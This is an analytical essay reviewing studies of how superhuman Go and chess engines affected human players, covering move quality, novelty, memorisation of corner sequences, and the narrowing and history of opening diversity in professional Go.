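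It is also somewhat unclear what the index measures. The paper calls it "1 − Gini" and describes it as the chance that two random games from the same day use the same opening. If "Gini" means the usual Gini coefficient, that description is wrong. If a day's games are spread evenly over ten openings, one minus the Gini coefficient is 1, but the chance of a match is 0.1. If every game uses the same one of those ten openings, one minus the Gini coefficient is 0.1 and the chance of a match is 1.

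Some researchers, however, use "Gini" for the chance that two random choices differ. One minus that is the chance that they match, which is exactly how the paper describes its index. This quantity is also called the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, and a fall in it would mean that openings had become more varied. The paper consistently treats a higher value as more diversity, so the description is probably a slip and the calculation is probably right. But if the description is literally correct, the sign of the update result is reversed, and so is that of the −0.59 if it uses the same index. The finding about repeated openings would not change, because it doesn't use the index. Anyone with the data could check in minutes which index was calculated.

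The daily figures probably don't cover all of Lichess either. The paper refers to all openings played on the platform, but it leaves out days with fewer than 100 games, and Lichess has 90 million games a month, or about three million a day. The threshold makes sense only if the figures cover just the games against bots, which average a couple of hundred a day in the study. Bots choose half the moves in those games, so if a popular bot went offline or changed its settings in the same fortnight as an update, the index could change even if no person played differently.

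The individual and site-wide results are also hard to reconcile. If an update led every player to accumulate 10% more reviews, which would be a lot in two weeks, the individual model would predict a rise in the chance of repeating an opening from 50% to about 50.1%. So small a change probably wouldn't show up in a noisy daily index. Perhaps better engines changed what people played by another route, such as the analysis board, which a count of reviewed games would miss. Otherwise, the drop after updates may have little to do with reviews.

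The players' level and their opponents also limit how far the study's results apply to experts. The players' average rating was 1,589, and they were playing bots. A bot doesn't look up a person's past games and prepare a surprise, so repeating one opening against it carries almost none of the risk that a grandmaster would face by being predictable. This is a reason to expect a weaker effect among professionals. However, the stronger players in the sample repeated their openings more after reviews, which suggests the opposite, although few of them were anywhere near professional strength.

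## Whether Go professionals became more original after AlphaGo

The Lichess results point weakly toward narrower play. The strongest evidence in the other direction comes from professional Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, found that after 2016 professionals began to leave known sequences earlier, and that their new moves got better. The writer Karlsson describes the change as a flourishing of creativity and skill, and suggests that experts in other fields might respond to superhuman AI in the same way. The main dispute is how much of this new play the professionals had memorised.

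### Decision quality and the novelty index

The study covers 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It uses only the first 60 moves of each game, so it includes nearly 100,000 games. For every move, KataGo simulated 10,000 alternative game patterns, or 58 billion in all. The first measure turns the usual comparison of win rates into a score out of 100:

decision quality = 100 − (win rate after the engine's move − win rate after the player's move)

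If the engine's move would have given the player a 55% chance of winning and the player's own move gave 52%, the decision scores 97.

The second measure uses the first move that makes a game's sequence unlike that of any earlier game in the database:

novelty index = 60 − number of the first new move

A game that follows an earlier one for nine moves and departs on the tenth has an index of 50. More than half of games depart before move 10, and 99% do so by move 21. Because nearly every game eventually becomes new, the study measures how early this happens rather than what share of each year's games were novel.

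The index tends to fall over time even if players' habits stay the same. The record of games grows every year, so players have to go further into a game to reach a sequence nobody has played. A rise in the index therefore means players have more than offset the effect of the growing record.

### The change after 2016

Decision quality was nearly flat for 66 years and then climbed. The novelty index rose sharply at about the same time. Both trends are adjusted for which players were active, so neither comes simply from a stronger or more adventurous generation replacing an older one.

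Shin and colleagues also compared the first new move of each game with all the other moves. The table shows their estimates in percentage points of win rate, relative to ordinary moves played before superhuman engines.

| Type of move | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |

Before engines, a move that hadn't appeared in earlier recorded games was about 0.6 points worse than an ordinary move. Afterwards, such moves were only about 0.09 points worse.

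Researchers suggest that engines led players to explore new moves, which may have improved their decisions. However, the first new move in each game accounts for only roughly 3% of the total rise in decision quality. Quality rose more on these moves than on others, but they make up only about one in 60 of the moves in the data. Novelty could have helped more than this if new moves led to positions that players handled better, but the regression doesn't test that.

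Engine checking could also explain the smaller penalty. Before engines, trying something new was a risk. Now players can check an idea at home and discard it if the win rate drops. Professionals might therefore play better new moves without having become better at inventing them.

### Did engines cause the improvement?

The timing of improvements in play suggests that access to an engine mattered more than seeing AlphaGo's games. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. Play barely improved in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but it improved clearly after October 2017, when the open-source engine Leela Zero came out and players could see win rates and expected continuations for any position. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn more from an AI's reasoning than from its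 actions. A simpler possibility is that professionals needed time and practice to absorb the new ideas.

South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group. Men serve for 18 to 24 months, mostly on base and without a computer powerful enough to study with an engine. Professionals who were serving showed no clear improvement over the period, while those with access to engines did. This supports the view that engines caused the improvement, but the soldiers also missed ordinary practice. They could play in at most one tournament a month, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

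Choi and colleagues had no record of who used engines, so they compared groups that probably differed in how much they used them. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), an earlier draft of the paper, covered 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals, and the final version has slightly fewer. Before the first strong public engine, professionals' first 30 moves each lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of win rate compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards the average loss was about 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of 30.5%. Chinese and Korean players improved more than Japanese players, who had shown less interest in AlphaGo. The release of Crazy Stone, a Go program far weaker than professionals, brought no improvement, which suggests that having a computer to practise with wasn't enough.

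Players under about 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. Weaker professionals also improved somewhat more than stronger ones, which narrowed the gap between them. The improvement was up to 49.3% in the bottom deciles and 44.8% in the top one. Younger players' winning rate against older ones rose from 53.1% to 58.5%, though some of that rise may be unrelated to engines, because over five years teenagers mature and older players decline.

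Relative to older players, younger players raised their rate of matching the engine's first choice by 3.1 percentage points, but their rate of playing any of its top five choices rose by only 1.8 points. The other 1.3 points must have come from moves the engine ranked second to fifth, so younger players were giving up some reasonable alternatives, as well as bad moves, in favour of its first choice. Memorising the top recommendation would be expected to produce this pattern, though a player with better judgement would also find that move more often.

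### Five tests for memorisation

Shin and colleagues take seriously the possibility that players memorised engine moves without understanding them. They looked for changes that memorisation would have trouble producing:

- They dropped every move that matched the engine's first choice, about 40% of the total. The quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016.
- They examined moves 21 to 50, when almost every game has reached a board that nobody has seen before. These moves improved too.
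- They examined replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's choice, which should take a player out of a memorised line. The replies also improved.
- They dropped first new moves that matched the engine's choice. The remaining ones still came earlier in the game than they used to.
- They generated 600,000 moves of engine self-play and inserted them into the record just before AlphaGo's victory. A player who copied an opening from those games would no longer get credit for novelty, but the trend hardly changed.

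The authors conclude that memorisation cannot be the only explanation for the rise in quality and novelty.

### The objection from corner sequences

tuesdaybornwhale, in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, rejects all of these arguments against memorisation. The author, a competitive Go player who also teaches, says the researchers have borrowed an idea of novelty from chess that doesn't suit Go. A chess player memorises positions of the whole board. In the early stages of a Go game, the corners have little effect on one another, so a Go player memorises a separate joseki for each.

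The post describes one of the author's practice games. By move 7, the position no longer matched any game in a database of 80,000, but at move 36 both players were still playing moves they had memorised for that part of the board. The author estimates that a typical tournament game requires only five to ten real decisions before move 60.

A simplified example shows how this could inflate the novelty index. Suppose professionals know five joseki and can use any of them in each of the four corners. That gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, ignoring the order of play. If they all switch to three new joseki recommended by an engine, only 81 combinations remain, but none of them has appeared before. Play would be much less varied, yet the first games after the switch would all count as novel and would depart from the record early. The effect would fade as players used up the new combinations, so it may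 not explain the whole rise. But other researchers have reported a fall in the variety of corner sequences.

This objection most easily explains the result for moves 21 to 50. A board position at move 30 may be unfamiliar as a whole even if every corner is familiar, so players may still be playing memorised moves.

Excluding the engine's first choices does little to rule out memorisation either. According to tuesdaybornwhale, early positions often have more than ten moves that the engine rates almost equally, and strong players know many of them. A player who has memorised the engine's third choice will still improve on a move from 2010. A game's first new move may also be memorised, even if it differs from the engine's choice.

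Looking at replies to an opponent's departure from the top choice is a better idea, but the study counts any departure, even a second-best move to which the player may know the standard answer. The test would be stronger if it kept only departures that lower the opponent's win rate by, say, five points, since players have less reason to prepare for bad moves.

Inserting the engine games rules out the possibility that professionals were replaying the engine's usual whole-board openings. At 60 moves per game, the 600,000 inserted moves make up about 10,000 openings. If professionals had been replaying the usual ones, many of their games would have matched these, and the rise in novelty should have shrunk. But 10,000 games can't contain every arrangement of the engine's corner sequences, so players could still have assembled their "new" games from memorised parts.

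All five tests therefore count against the idea that professionals copied whole openings or copied only the engine's first choice. None of them rules out memorised joseki, which is the more likely kind of memorisation in Go. A direct test would measure when the first new move appears within each corner instead of on the whole board. If those moves also came earlier after 2016, the case for originality would be much stronger.

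Even if players memorise every corner sequence, they still have to choose which ones to combine, because a joseki that works well beside one neighbouring corner may work badly beside another. Early novelty may therefore reflect some judgement about the whole board. Although tuesdaybornwhale accepts that this judgement is important, the author thinks it only becomes difficult much later in the game.

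### Did play improve after the opening?

The critic claims more broadly that professionals haven't really improved at all. According to the critic, Shin, Kim and Kim found no improvement after move 60, games usually last about 240 moves, and the first 60 rarely decide the result.

Shin, Kim and Kim counted each player's moves separately and found improvement up to a player's 50th move, which is about move 100 of the game. The 2023 paper incorrectly describes this result as covering moves 1 to 60. Its own analysis lists improvements only up to move 50 of the game, so the two papers seem to disagree about moves 51 to 100. Part of the reason may be that one covers only Koreans, who took to engines quickly, while the other has a broader sample.

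If the later cut-off is right, memorised corner sequences explain less of the improvement. By move 100, players have usually been fighting across several areas for some time, and few of those positions come from memorised sequences. The lack of visible improvement after move 100 is still striking, given how much of the game remains.

Choi and colleagues provide another check by repeating their comparison of younger and older players over more of the game. Younger players improved by 0.203 points per move more than older players over moves 1 to 30, and by 0.050 more over moves 1 to 180. If they had gained nothing extra after move 30, the second figure would have been 0.034. The difference implies an extra gain of about 0.02 points per move between moves 31 and 180, roughly a tenth of the extra gain in the opening. The calculation is rough, partly because some games end before move 180, but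 it suggests that the later improvement was small, at least relative to older players. In their 2021 draft, Choi and colleagues suggest repetition as one reason, since opening positions recur in practice games and middlegame positions rarely do.

Win rates also make early mistakes look larger than late ones. White receives bonus points, called komi, for moving second. On an empty board, tuesdaybornwhale's computer gives White a 60% chance of winning with a komi of 7.5 and 44% with 6.5, so a single point is worth 16 percentage points. Later in the game, one player is often far ahead, and a one-point mistake hardly changes the win rate. A player whose chance has fallen to 10% can't lose another 15 percentage points, however badly they play.

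This objection doesn't undermine the finding that openings improved, which compares the same stage of the game in different years, but it does weaken comparisons between stages. It also works against the critic's own conclusion, since a measure that misses late mistakes may also miss late improvement. The measure probably still registers many mistakes after the opening, because *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier version of the 2021 paper, reported that players lose the most win rate per move in the middle of the game. Modern engines can estimate the score, so measuring losses in points instead of win rate would help settle the matter.

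The 2020 paper also describes a 13-year-old professional who secretly used an engine in an online tournament match in September 2020 and later confessed. Over the player's first 50 moves, the average loss was 1.02 points of win rate, compared with 2.35 in 51 other games. The measure of decision quality correctly picked out the unusual match, but it did so by giving a higher score to moves the player had copied.

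### More complicated positions

The best evidence of a change in play after the opening comes from *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026). They measured strategic tension, which is how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another. Players can treat each local fight separately when tension is low, but when it is high, a move in one area may decide whether stones in several others survive.

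To calculate it, the researchers divide the board into groups of connected stones and zones of disputed empty space. KataGo estimates who will end up owning each point. The researchers then add a stone at a random empty point, ask the engine again, and record how the expected ownership of each group or zone changes. After several such trials, the strength of the link between items i and j is

w(i, j) = e^(−d/L) × |average of ΔᵢΔⱼ| × √(EᵢEⱼ) / 19

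Here Δ is the change in expected ownership and d is the distance between the two items. L is a length that shrinks as the board fills up, so distant links count for less. E adjusts for zone size and the number of empty points a group touches, and 19 is the width of the board. The researchers put all the links into a matrix and take its largest eigenvalue as the tension of the position. Tension is high when many groups and zones are strongly linked at once. The "tension load" of a set of games is the sum of the average tension at each of the first 200 moves.

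In professional games from 1980 to 2026, with about 150 sampled for each four-year period, tension load was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Tension within a game is highest in the middlegame. Professional games after 2016 had more tension than those from 2000–2015, and their average was only slightly below that of games played by Leela Zero.

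AlphaGo can't have started a rise that began in 2008. Cerioli and colleagues point out that early search-based programs such as Crazy Stone appeared around then. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, and Choi and colleagues found no benefit from a later version of Crazy Stone. A change in style that arose among human players seems at least as likely an explanation. The sample also combines Japanese titles with international cups, and the mix might have shifted. Engine influence is a more plausible explanation for the peak after 2016 than for the earlier rise.

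Higher tension doesn't mean better play. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger, because beginners fill the board with messy local fights. Random moves also produce more tension than professional ones. This makes general improvement an unlikely explanation for the rise among professionals, but it also means the study doesn't show whether they now play the middlegame better. The researchers found that human error rates still climb through the late middlegame in close games. They conclude that people have learned to enter complicated positions but find them harder to handle than engines do.

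The study is therefore relevant to play after the opening, since professionals now reach a different kind of middlegame. Memorisation could still explain part of this change. If engine-approved joseki leave more groups unsettled, players who memorise them will reach more complicated middlegames without having changed how they think there. Comparing older and newer games that left the opening with similar tension would help separate the effect of memorisation from changes in how players think.

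The published averages are weak evidence that play became more varied. Measured by the average distance between successive moves and the number of stones captured, professionals moved closer to the engines over the decades, mainly because they captured more stones. They did not move closer in other habits. Engines in computer tournaments often play far from the previous move, while modern professionals play slightly closer to it than their predecessors did. If many professionals are moving toward the same engine-like style, their middlegames may be growing more alike even as each one becomes more complicated. The averages can't settle this because they don't show how much professionals differ from one another within each period.

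## The narrowing of corner patterns in professional Go

Corner sequences are the easiest part of Go for professionals to memorise, and they provide the clearest measurement of convergence among experts. For *The dual edges of AI*, Choi and colleagues collected 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021, with about 15 million moves by 1,714 players. They defined a pattern as the first eight moves in one corner, played alternately by the two players, and tracked each pattern's share of corner play by year. They divided the data at February 2017, when the engine Leela came out.

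The study focused on the first corner where the players fought, because stones already on the board affect which sequences make sense later. It also discarded corners where one player moved twice in a row. That left 80,952 corner sequences from 52,507 games, with a quarter of the games contributing none. This averages about 1.5 sequences per remaining game, so some games must have supplied more than one corner.

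### From 200 patterns to 20

Until 2017, no small group of patterns dominated professional play. That changed soon after Leela's release.

| Measure | Before Leela | After Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Top-four share | 8–13% | up to 37% |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman Index | about 0.005 | about 0.05 |
| Effective number, 1/HHI | about 200 | about 20 |
| Share of the most popular post-2017 pattern | almost 0% | up to 18.7% |

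The chance that two corners picked at random from the same year followed the same eight moves rose from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 20. With roughly 4,300 sequences a year, the limited sample size adds only about 0.0002 to the index.

A single pattern accounts for much of the rise. If it reached its 18.7% share in the year when the index stood at 0.05, it contributed 0.187², or 0.035, of that total. The remaining corners would then have been about as varied as 44 equally popular patterns, compared with 20 when the pattern is included. But 44 is still less than a quarter of the earlier figure, so the narrowing went well beyond this one pattern.

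Two patterns match only if all eight moves match, so a modest increase in agreement at each move can produce the tenfold change over the whole sequence. The average chance that two players who have followed the same moves so far will also agree on the next one, calculated as the eighth root of the index, rose from about 52% to 69%. Professionals still had real choices in the corner after 2017, but they disagreed less often.

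### An old joseki and its replacement

The five corner patterns that were most popular before 2017 quickly fell out of use. Four of the five that replaced them had been rare. The early 3-3 invasion, which AlphaGo made popular, is an example of an engine changing a joseki.

When Black has a stone on the 4-4 point, on the fourth line from both edges of a corner, White can invade diagonally underneath it, on the 3-3 point. Black blocks on one side, White extends along the other, and Black extends too, keeping White shut in. In the old joseki, White then reached out along the second line, Black stopped the advance, White connected the stones, and Black repaired the weak point in the wall. White got a small, safe corner, and Black got a strong outside wall, which had long discouraged players from invading.

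In the new version, White leaves out the last four moves and plays elsewhere. White can usually still save the corner stones if Black attacks them, and can play the second-line moves later if they become useful. White has the next move in both versions, so the important difference is the state of Black's wall. The old exchange made White's corner safer but also removed the wall's main weakness.

Engines show only that the new version gives White a higher win rate, so players inferred this explanation themselves. It implies that humans had overvalued the wall and undervalued the option to wait.

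The new patterns also seem to be fairer. Choi and colleagues checked how far each move in a pattern shifted the win rate, and found that the post-2017 favourites kept the two sides much closer to even. Professionals were therefore replacing flawed sequences with better ones, but that doesn't fully explain why they settled on so few. Engines often rate many early moves almost equally, as tuesdaybornwhale points out, though a ranked list still puts one of them at the top.

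The eight-move definition doesn't suit the new 3-3 joseki very well. The joseki's short form has only five stones in the corner, counting Black's original one. If White is the first to return, the moves keep alternating and the sequence counts, but if Black returns first, the corner is excluded. Professionals may now leave more corners unfinished than they used to, which would change the sample as well as the play. Choi and colleagues repeated their analysis with ten moves, but a longer definition excludes even more unfinished corners. A better check would be to treat a corner as complete whenever both players leave it.

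### Why the strongest players converged most

Before Leela, the top and bottom tenths of professionals had similar levels of concentration in their corner patterns. Concentration then rose in both groups, but more in the top tenth. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns that the top tenth started, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth.

In 2003, the ten leading patterns of 2021 had combined shares of only 4.02% and 2.48% in the two groups. Using these figures as the baseline exaggerates the narrowing, since any list of current favourites will include patterns that used to be rare. A fairer baseline is the combined share of the ten favourites of 2003. Before Leela, the top four patterns had at most 13% of corner play, or 3.25% each on average, and no lower-ranked pattern can have exceeded that average. The ten favourites of 2003 therefore had at most about 33%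 between them. An increase from there to between half and two-thirds is still large.

Choi and colleagues think that stronger players are better at working out why an engine's move is good and how to play the positions that follow. They add that the best professionals had no stronger human to learn from, so they had more reason to study with an engine. The study's data offer some support for the first explanation. Players can drop a bad sequence just by seeing its win rate, but to take up a new one they need to know how to continue. The most popular old pattern declined almost as much among the weakest professionals as among the strongest, while the most popular new one spread further among the strongest.

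But even the strongest professionals may not understand the new patterns very deeply. *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) reproduces Michelle Kim's interviews with leading figures in Korean Go, which MIT Technology Review published in February 2026. One interviewee, the Go professor Nam Chi-hyung, says top players can emulate engine moves but haven't yet deduced the general principles behind them.

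Memory and practice time could produce the same gap between strong and weak players. In a computer-chess forum discussion of the interviews, started by smatovic (*Article*, 2026), Uri Blass suggested that top players may remember more opening moves for the same amount of study. They may also study more. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, spends over ten hours a day with AI, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (*第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026). Age and nationality might also matter, since younger players and those from China and Korea improved most after engines arrived, and the top tenth probably includes more of them.

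The gap between the groups is also small at the level of individual moves. One pattern is 27% more common in the top tenth (66.8% against 52.6%), but players there would need to be only about 3% more likely to stay on the sequence at each of its eight moves to produce that difference. Completing a pattern takes two players, and strong players often meet each other. Choi and colleagues assign each pattern to the player who started it and also break the results down by the opponent's strength.

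Being predictable probably hurts a Go player less than it hurts a chess player. If a joseki is balanced, an opponent who expects it gains little, and play in the other corners soon makes the whole-board position unfamiliar. This could help explain why the best Go players were so willing to use the same few patterns.

In their earlier work on move quality, Choi and colleagues found that weaker professionals improved somewhat more than stronger ones. This is compatible with the strongest players converging most, because a weaker player who replaces a bad move with the engine's third choice plays better without playing more like everyone else.

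### Did engines cause the narrowing?

Choi and colleagues infer the effect of engines from the timing of the change, because they have no control group of professionals who were unable to use engines. The top-four share stayed between 8% and 13% from 2003 until Leela's release, despite the arrival of other Go software and new star players, and then roughly tripled. A gradual cause, such as better coaching or generational change, would be unlikely to produce such a sudden increase.

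The particular patterns that became popular are stronger evidence of AI influence than the timing alone. If professionals had converged for reasons unrelated to AI, they would most likely have settled on patterns that were already fairly popular. Most of the new favourites had been rare, and they were unusually well balanced by the engine's win rates. Professionals would be very unlikely to adopt these patterns together, just after superhuman programs appeared, without any influence from AI.

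Data on individual moves show a similar trend. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an analysis of about 300 years of human games using a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The share of human moves that matched the program's choice had long been growing, presumably because people were getting better at Go, and it rose steeply from 2017. The earlier growth shows that players can become more like an engine without having one, but because that growth was slower, the steep rise is harder to explain without AI.

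The evidence that AI caused the narrowing is therefore good, but the evidence that private study with engines was responsible is weaker. The figures are annual, so they can't separate the effect of private study from that of other events in 2017, when an upgraded AlphaGo won 60 online games and played a match against Ke Jie, and DeepMind released AlphaGo Teach. Professionals could have copied moves from all of these without running an engine. They could also have copied one another, since game records spread quickly online. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) notes that the diversity of Go openings was already falling before superhuman AI, and argues that researchers have to separate an AI's effect from that of the information network that spread its ideas. Beheim studied the first two moves of each game and found that the burst of change after AlphaGo was brief and small by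 historical standards.

A better test would be to calculate the index separately for groups with different access to engines. Korean professionals in military service couldn't easily study with one, but they could presumably still see other people's games. If their corner patterns had narrowed as fast as everyone else's, copying human games would be enough to explain the narrowing. If they had kept the old variety until they left the army, private engine study would look much more important. There may be too few games by serving professionals to measure this well. In that case, comparing Japan with China and Korea would be a reasonable substitute.

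### Why whole games still look new

The fall in corner variety is compatible with Shin and colleagues' finding that professionals' games became novel earlier after 2016. Play can become both more novel and more concentrated if professionals drop the old patterns and take up the same few new ones.

Even a small set of shared patterns can produce a huge number of different games. Twenty equally popular patterns in each of four corners give 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations, and 200 patterns give 1.6 billion. The database averages under 3,700 games a year. If the choice in one corner doesn't affect the others, and the order of play is ignored, then even after a narrowing from 200 patterns to 20, a game would have only about a 2% chance of matching at least one game from the previous year in all four corners. Almost every game would look new in either case, so whole-board novelty is a poor way to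 detect a loss of variety in the corners.

Choi and colleagues think that earlier studies of individual moves missed the strategic knowledge that the Go community has refined over generations. In their view, a joseki embodies this knowledge, while a single move may be a tactical choice. If they are right, professionals now share a smaller but newer and more accurate body of strategic knowledge.

The published figures combine many players, so they can't show whether individual professionals use more or fewer patterns than before. Since the records identify the players, researchers could calculate the effective number of patterns for each person and compare it with the number for the group.

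Choi and colleagues also found that, after Leela, players spent less time on the standard patterns and more on the later part of the game, which is harder to prepare. This fits with memorisation, because a player who remembers a sequence doesn't need to work it out again. Studying with engines may therefore have narrowed corner play while giving professionals more time for original thinking elsewhere.

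### Match rates in the Korean league

A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (baduk is Korean for Go) found that professionals chose the same move as an engine 28.5% of the time on average. Shin Jin-seo, whom Korean fans call "Shintelligence" because his play resembles an engine's, did so 37.5% of the time. MIT Technology Review also cites a 2023 study in which more than a third of top players' moves matched AI recommendations.

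These numbers are easy to over-interpret, because many Go positions have one obvious move that a strong human and an engine will both find. Shin and colleagues found that about 40% of professional moves in their data matched the engine's first choice, even though most of those moves were played before 2016. Their study covered only the first 60 moves and used its own engine settings, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the league's. But the result shows that a rate of 30–40% can arise with little or no copying. To measure the effect of engines, the league would need to calculate the same rate for games from 2010.

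The gap between Shin Jin-seo and the average is similarly hard to interpret, because the best human player should agree with a superhuman engine more often than others do, whether through memory or good judgement. Separate figures for the opening and the middlegame would be more useful, since a gap only in the opening would suggest better preparation.

### What professionals say about creativity

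Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, is the best-known critic of engine-led play. He told MIT Technology Review that Go had been an art, and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art." In The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), Lee says he retired because he no longer enjoyed the game. Ke Jie complained in 2021 that the endless repetition of the same openings was "very tiring and painful to watch". His complaint closely matches the corner data, which also end in 2021.

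Active players in the interviews are more positive, though they also describe following the engine. Shin Jin-seo accepts that he has to follow it "to some extent" and spends a lot of time trying to understand why it chose a move. Kim Chae-young, one of the top female players, had to abandon much of what she had learned in years of training and now tries to develop an intuition for the engine's moves.

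Michelle Kim writes that the crux of the game has moved to the middlegame, where calculation matters more than creativity. But the middlegame has too many possibilities to memorise, so players still have to rely on their own judgement. Her article also describes players' recognisable styles, such as Shin Jin-seo's combative play and Kim Chae-young's skill at handling chaotic positions.

Lee Sedol's view isn't entirely negative either. Lee suggests in the same interviews that AI might help humans play a masterpiece, and in September 2026 said that Go had shown how quickly people's abilities rise as they understand and learn from AI. 장 (2026) reported these remarks in a Korean newspaper article, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, whose headline says that more use of AI brings out new "human moves". Lee's recent comments don't contradict the older complaint, because they are mainly about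 strength and the complaint is about art.

Engines have also opened elite training to more people, especially women. For decades, ambitious players studied under top male professionals and practised in male circles that women found hard to enter. According to Nam, women can now get much better training by studying with AI. Kim Chae-young says engine analysis also removed a psychological barrier by showing how often the top men make mistakes.

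In 2022, Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international Go tournament, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo. Two years later, Kim Chae-young, the only woman taking part, won the postseason playoffs of the Korean Go League. Two players' successes aren't enough to establish how much the overall gap between men and women has closed or how much engines contributed. Blass notes that chess has seen no similar narrowing, although it has had strong engines for longer. One possible reason is that access to human teachers was a bigger obstacle in Go. Another poster in smatovic's thread points out that Go students traditionally lived in a master's house.

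## Four centuries of Go openings

Choi and colleagues' corner data begin in 2003, about a decade after players started meeting on online Go servers, so the data can't show how varied professional openings were before then. Beheim uses 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The variety of openings in these games was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so superhuman engines can't have caused the decline to that point.

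### Why two moves can stand for an opening

The games come from GoGoD, a database that Go historians have curated since 2001. Beheim removed games with handicap stones and all games involving engines, then rotated or reflected the rest so that Black's first stone is always in the top-right quarter of the board. Otherwise, the same opening could appear in eight versions.

Go notation gives each point a letter for its column and a number for its row. In the opening Q16,D16, Black plays the 4-4 point in the top-right corner and White plays the 4-4 point in the top-left. Of the 16,902 possible pairs of first and second moves, eight account for 90% of games.

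To test whether two moves are enough to describe an opening, Beheim compared the first 50 moves of 6,000 randomly chosen games by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list of moves into another. For example, a 1916 game and a 2017 game both start with R16, D17, Q3 and then diverge, but later share a run of five moves, so they count as fairly similar. Beheim placed all the games on a two-dimensional map, with similar games close together. The main groups on the map corresponded to the first two moves, and the third move split them into smaller clusters. Players' later choices depend heavily on how the game began, although the rules of Go don't require this.

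The map is good evidence that two moves identify the broad family a game belongs to, but it provides little evidence about corner play. Edit distance compares coordinates, so the same joseki in two corners counts as unrelated moves. If professionals started using one joseki in all four corners, the map might hardly change.

The number of surviving games also varies enormously between periods.

| Period | Games | Players | Games per year |
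|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1867 | 2,930 | 305 | 11 |
| 1868–1945 | 5,886 | 436 | 75 |
| 1946–1972 | 6,134 | 881 | 227 |
| 1973–1991 | 15,330 | 1,972 | 807 |
| 1992–2015 | 56,509 | 3,334 | 2,355 |
| 2016–2024 | 31,559 | 1,852 | 3,507 |

Beheim corrected for much of this difference by repeatedly drawing 100 random games from each period. Because the early record contains so few games, Beheim also pooled those before 1850 into 25-year groups and those from 1850 to 1949 into five-year groups. A 25-year group can look more varied than a single year because it mixes several fashions, so comparisons are safest after 1950.

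### Variety before engines

In the 17th century, Chinese rules fixed the first four stones on the 4-4 points, so players had no choice of opening. Japanese players had dropped this rule, but for hundreds of years many of their games began in one of two ways, both with Black on a 3-4 point. Those openings have almost disappeared.

Players experimented most in the early 1930s, when young professionals led by Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen tried radically different openings without knowing whether they would work. In one period before 1945, presumably this one, the Shannon diversity among 197 players was 25.7, compared with 11.1 for the whole database.

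Most of these experiments died out after 1945. War and political division had disrupted the game, and its rules were changing. Komi, the bonus points White gets for moving second, became standard in the early 1950s. White no longer had to play so aggressively, and Black had to play less defensively. In *PGD* (2022), a large dataset of professional games, Black's win rate is 9% higher with a komi of 4.5 than with 7.5. Some openings may have vanished because they suited the old rules.

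Diversity then recovered and peaked in the early 1980s, when players were developing several new approaches, including Takemiya Masaki's "Cosmic" style, which used 4-4 points to build large, loose frameworks. Around 1985, Q16,D16 suddenly became very popular and displaced many rarer openings. Diversity fell to a low in 1996 and a deeper one in 2012.

Professionals in this period could abandon a move together without help from a computer. K16, played as the eighth move, had been growing in popularity and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 it was criticised by Go Seigen, one of the most admired players of the century, and it soon vanished from professional play. Players seem to have trusted one expert's judgement over the results of their own games, much as they might now trust an engine.

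### The years after AlphaGo

Opening diversity rose moderately after AlphaGo appeared. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between successive years spiked in 2018 and has since returned to its earlier level. Moves three to five followed a similar pattern.

Divergence measures how fast openings change, so its return to normal means only that each year's openings again resembled the previous year's, not that players went back to their old ones. Cerioli and colleagues note that strategic tension followed similar timing but never fell back to its old level. Players may have changed their habits quickly and then kept the new ones.

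Still, the change in the first two moves was small by historical standards. A few rare openings came back, such as Q16,C3, in which White answers on the 3-3 point of the opposite corner. No new family of openings appeared, and the main ones are those players established during the 20th century. Openings are still less varied than they were in the 1960s and 1970s. The popularity of individual openings had been rising and falling faster and faster since the internet arrived, so part of the rapid change around 2018 may continue an older trend.

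### Many small communities become a few large ones

Beheim's main alternative explanation for the loss of variety is how players are connected. High-level players usually review a game together after finishing it, so records of who played whom roughly show how ideas spread. Beheim linked players who had played each other and used an algorithm to find communities whose members mostly play one another. After the Second World War, Beheim found, opening diversity was highest when players belonged to many small communities and declined as a few very large ones replaced them.

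Diversity also tends to be highest when the number of players is moderate. The peak in the early 1980s came when there were about half as many players as now, and diversity has been lowest when there were the most players. Beheim left the period with 25.7 effective openings off the chart of this relationship because it was so extreme. Only 197 people were playing then, so the number of players can't determine variety on its own.

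These are correlations from a single history. Player numbers, international tournaments and online databases all grew over the same few decades, and any of them could have contributed to the decline. The network also omits contact through online play, because the database covers only games played in person. Algorithms of this kind tend to merge small groups when a network gets large, so the growth of the database may exaggerate the shift toward large communities.

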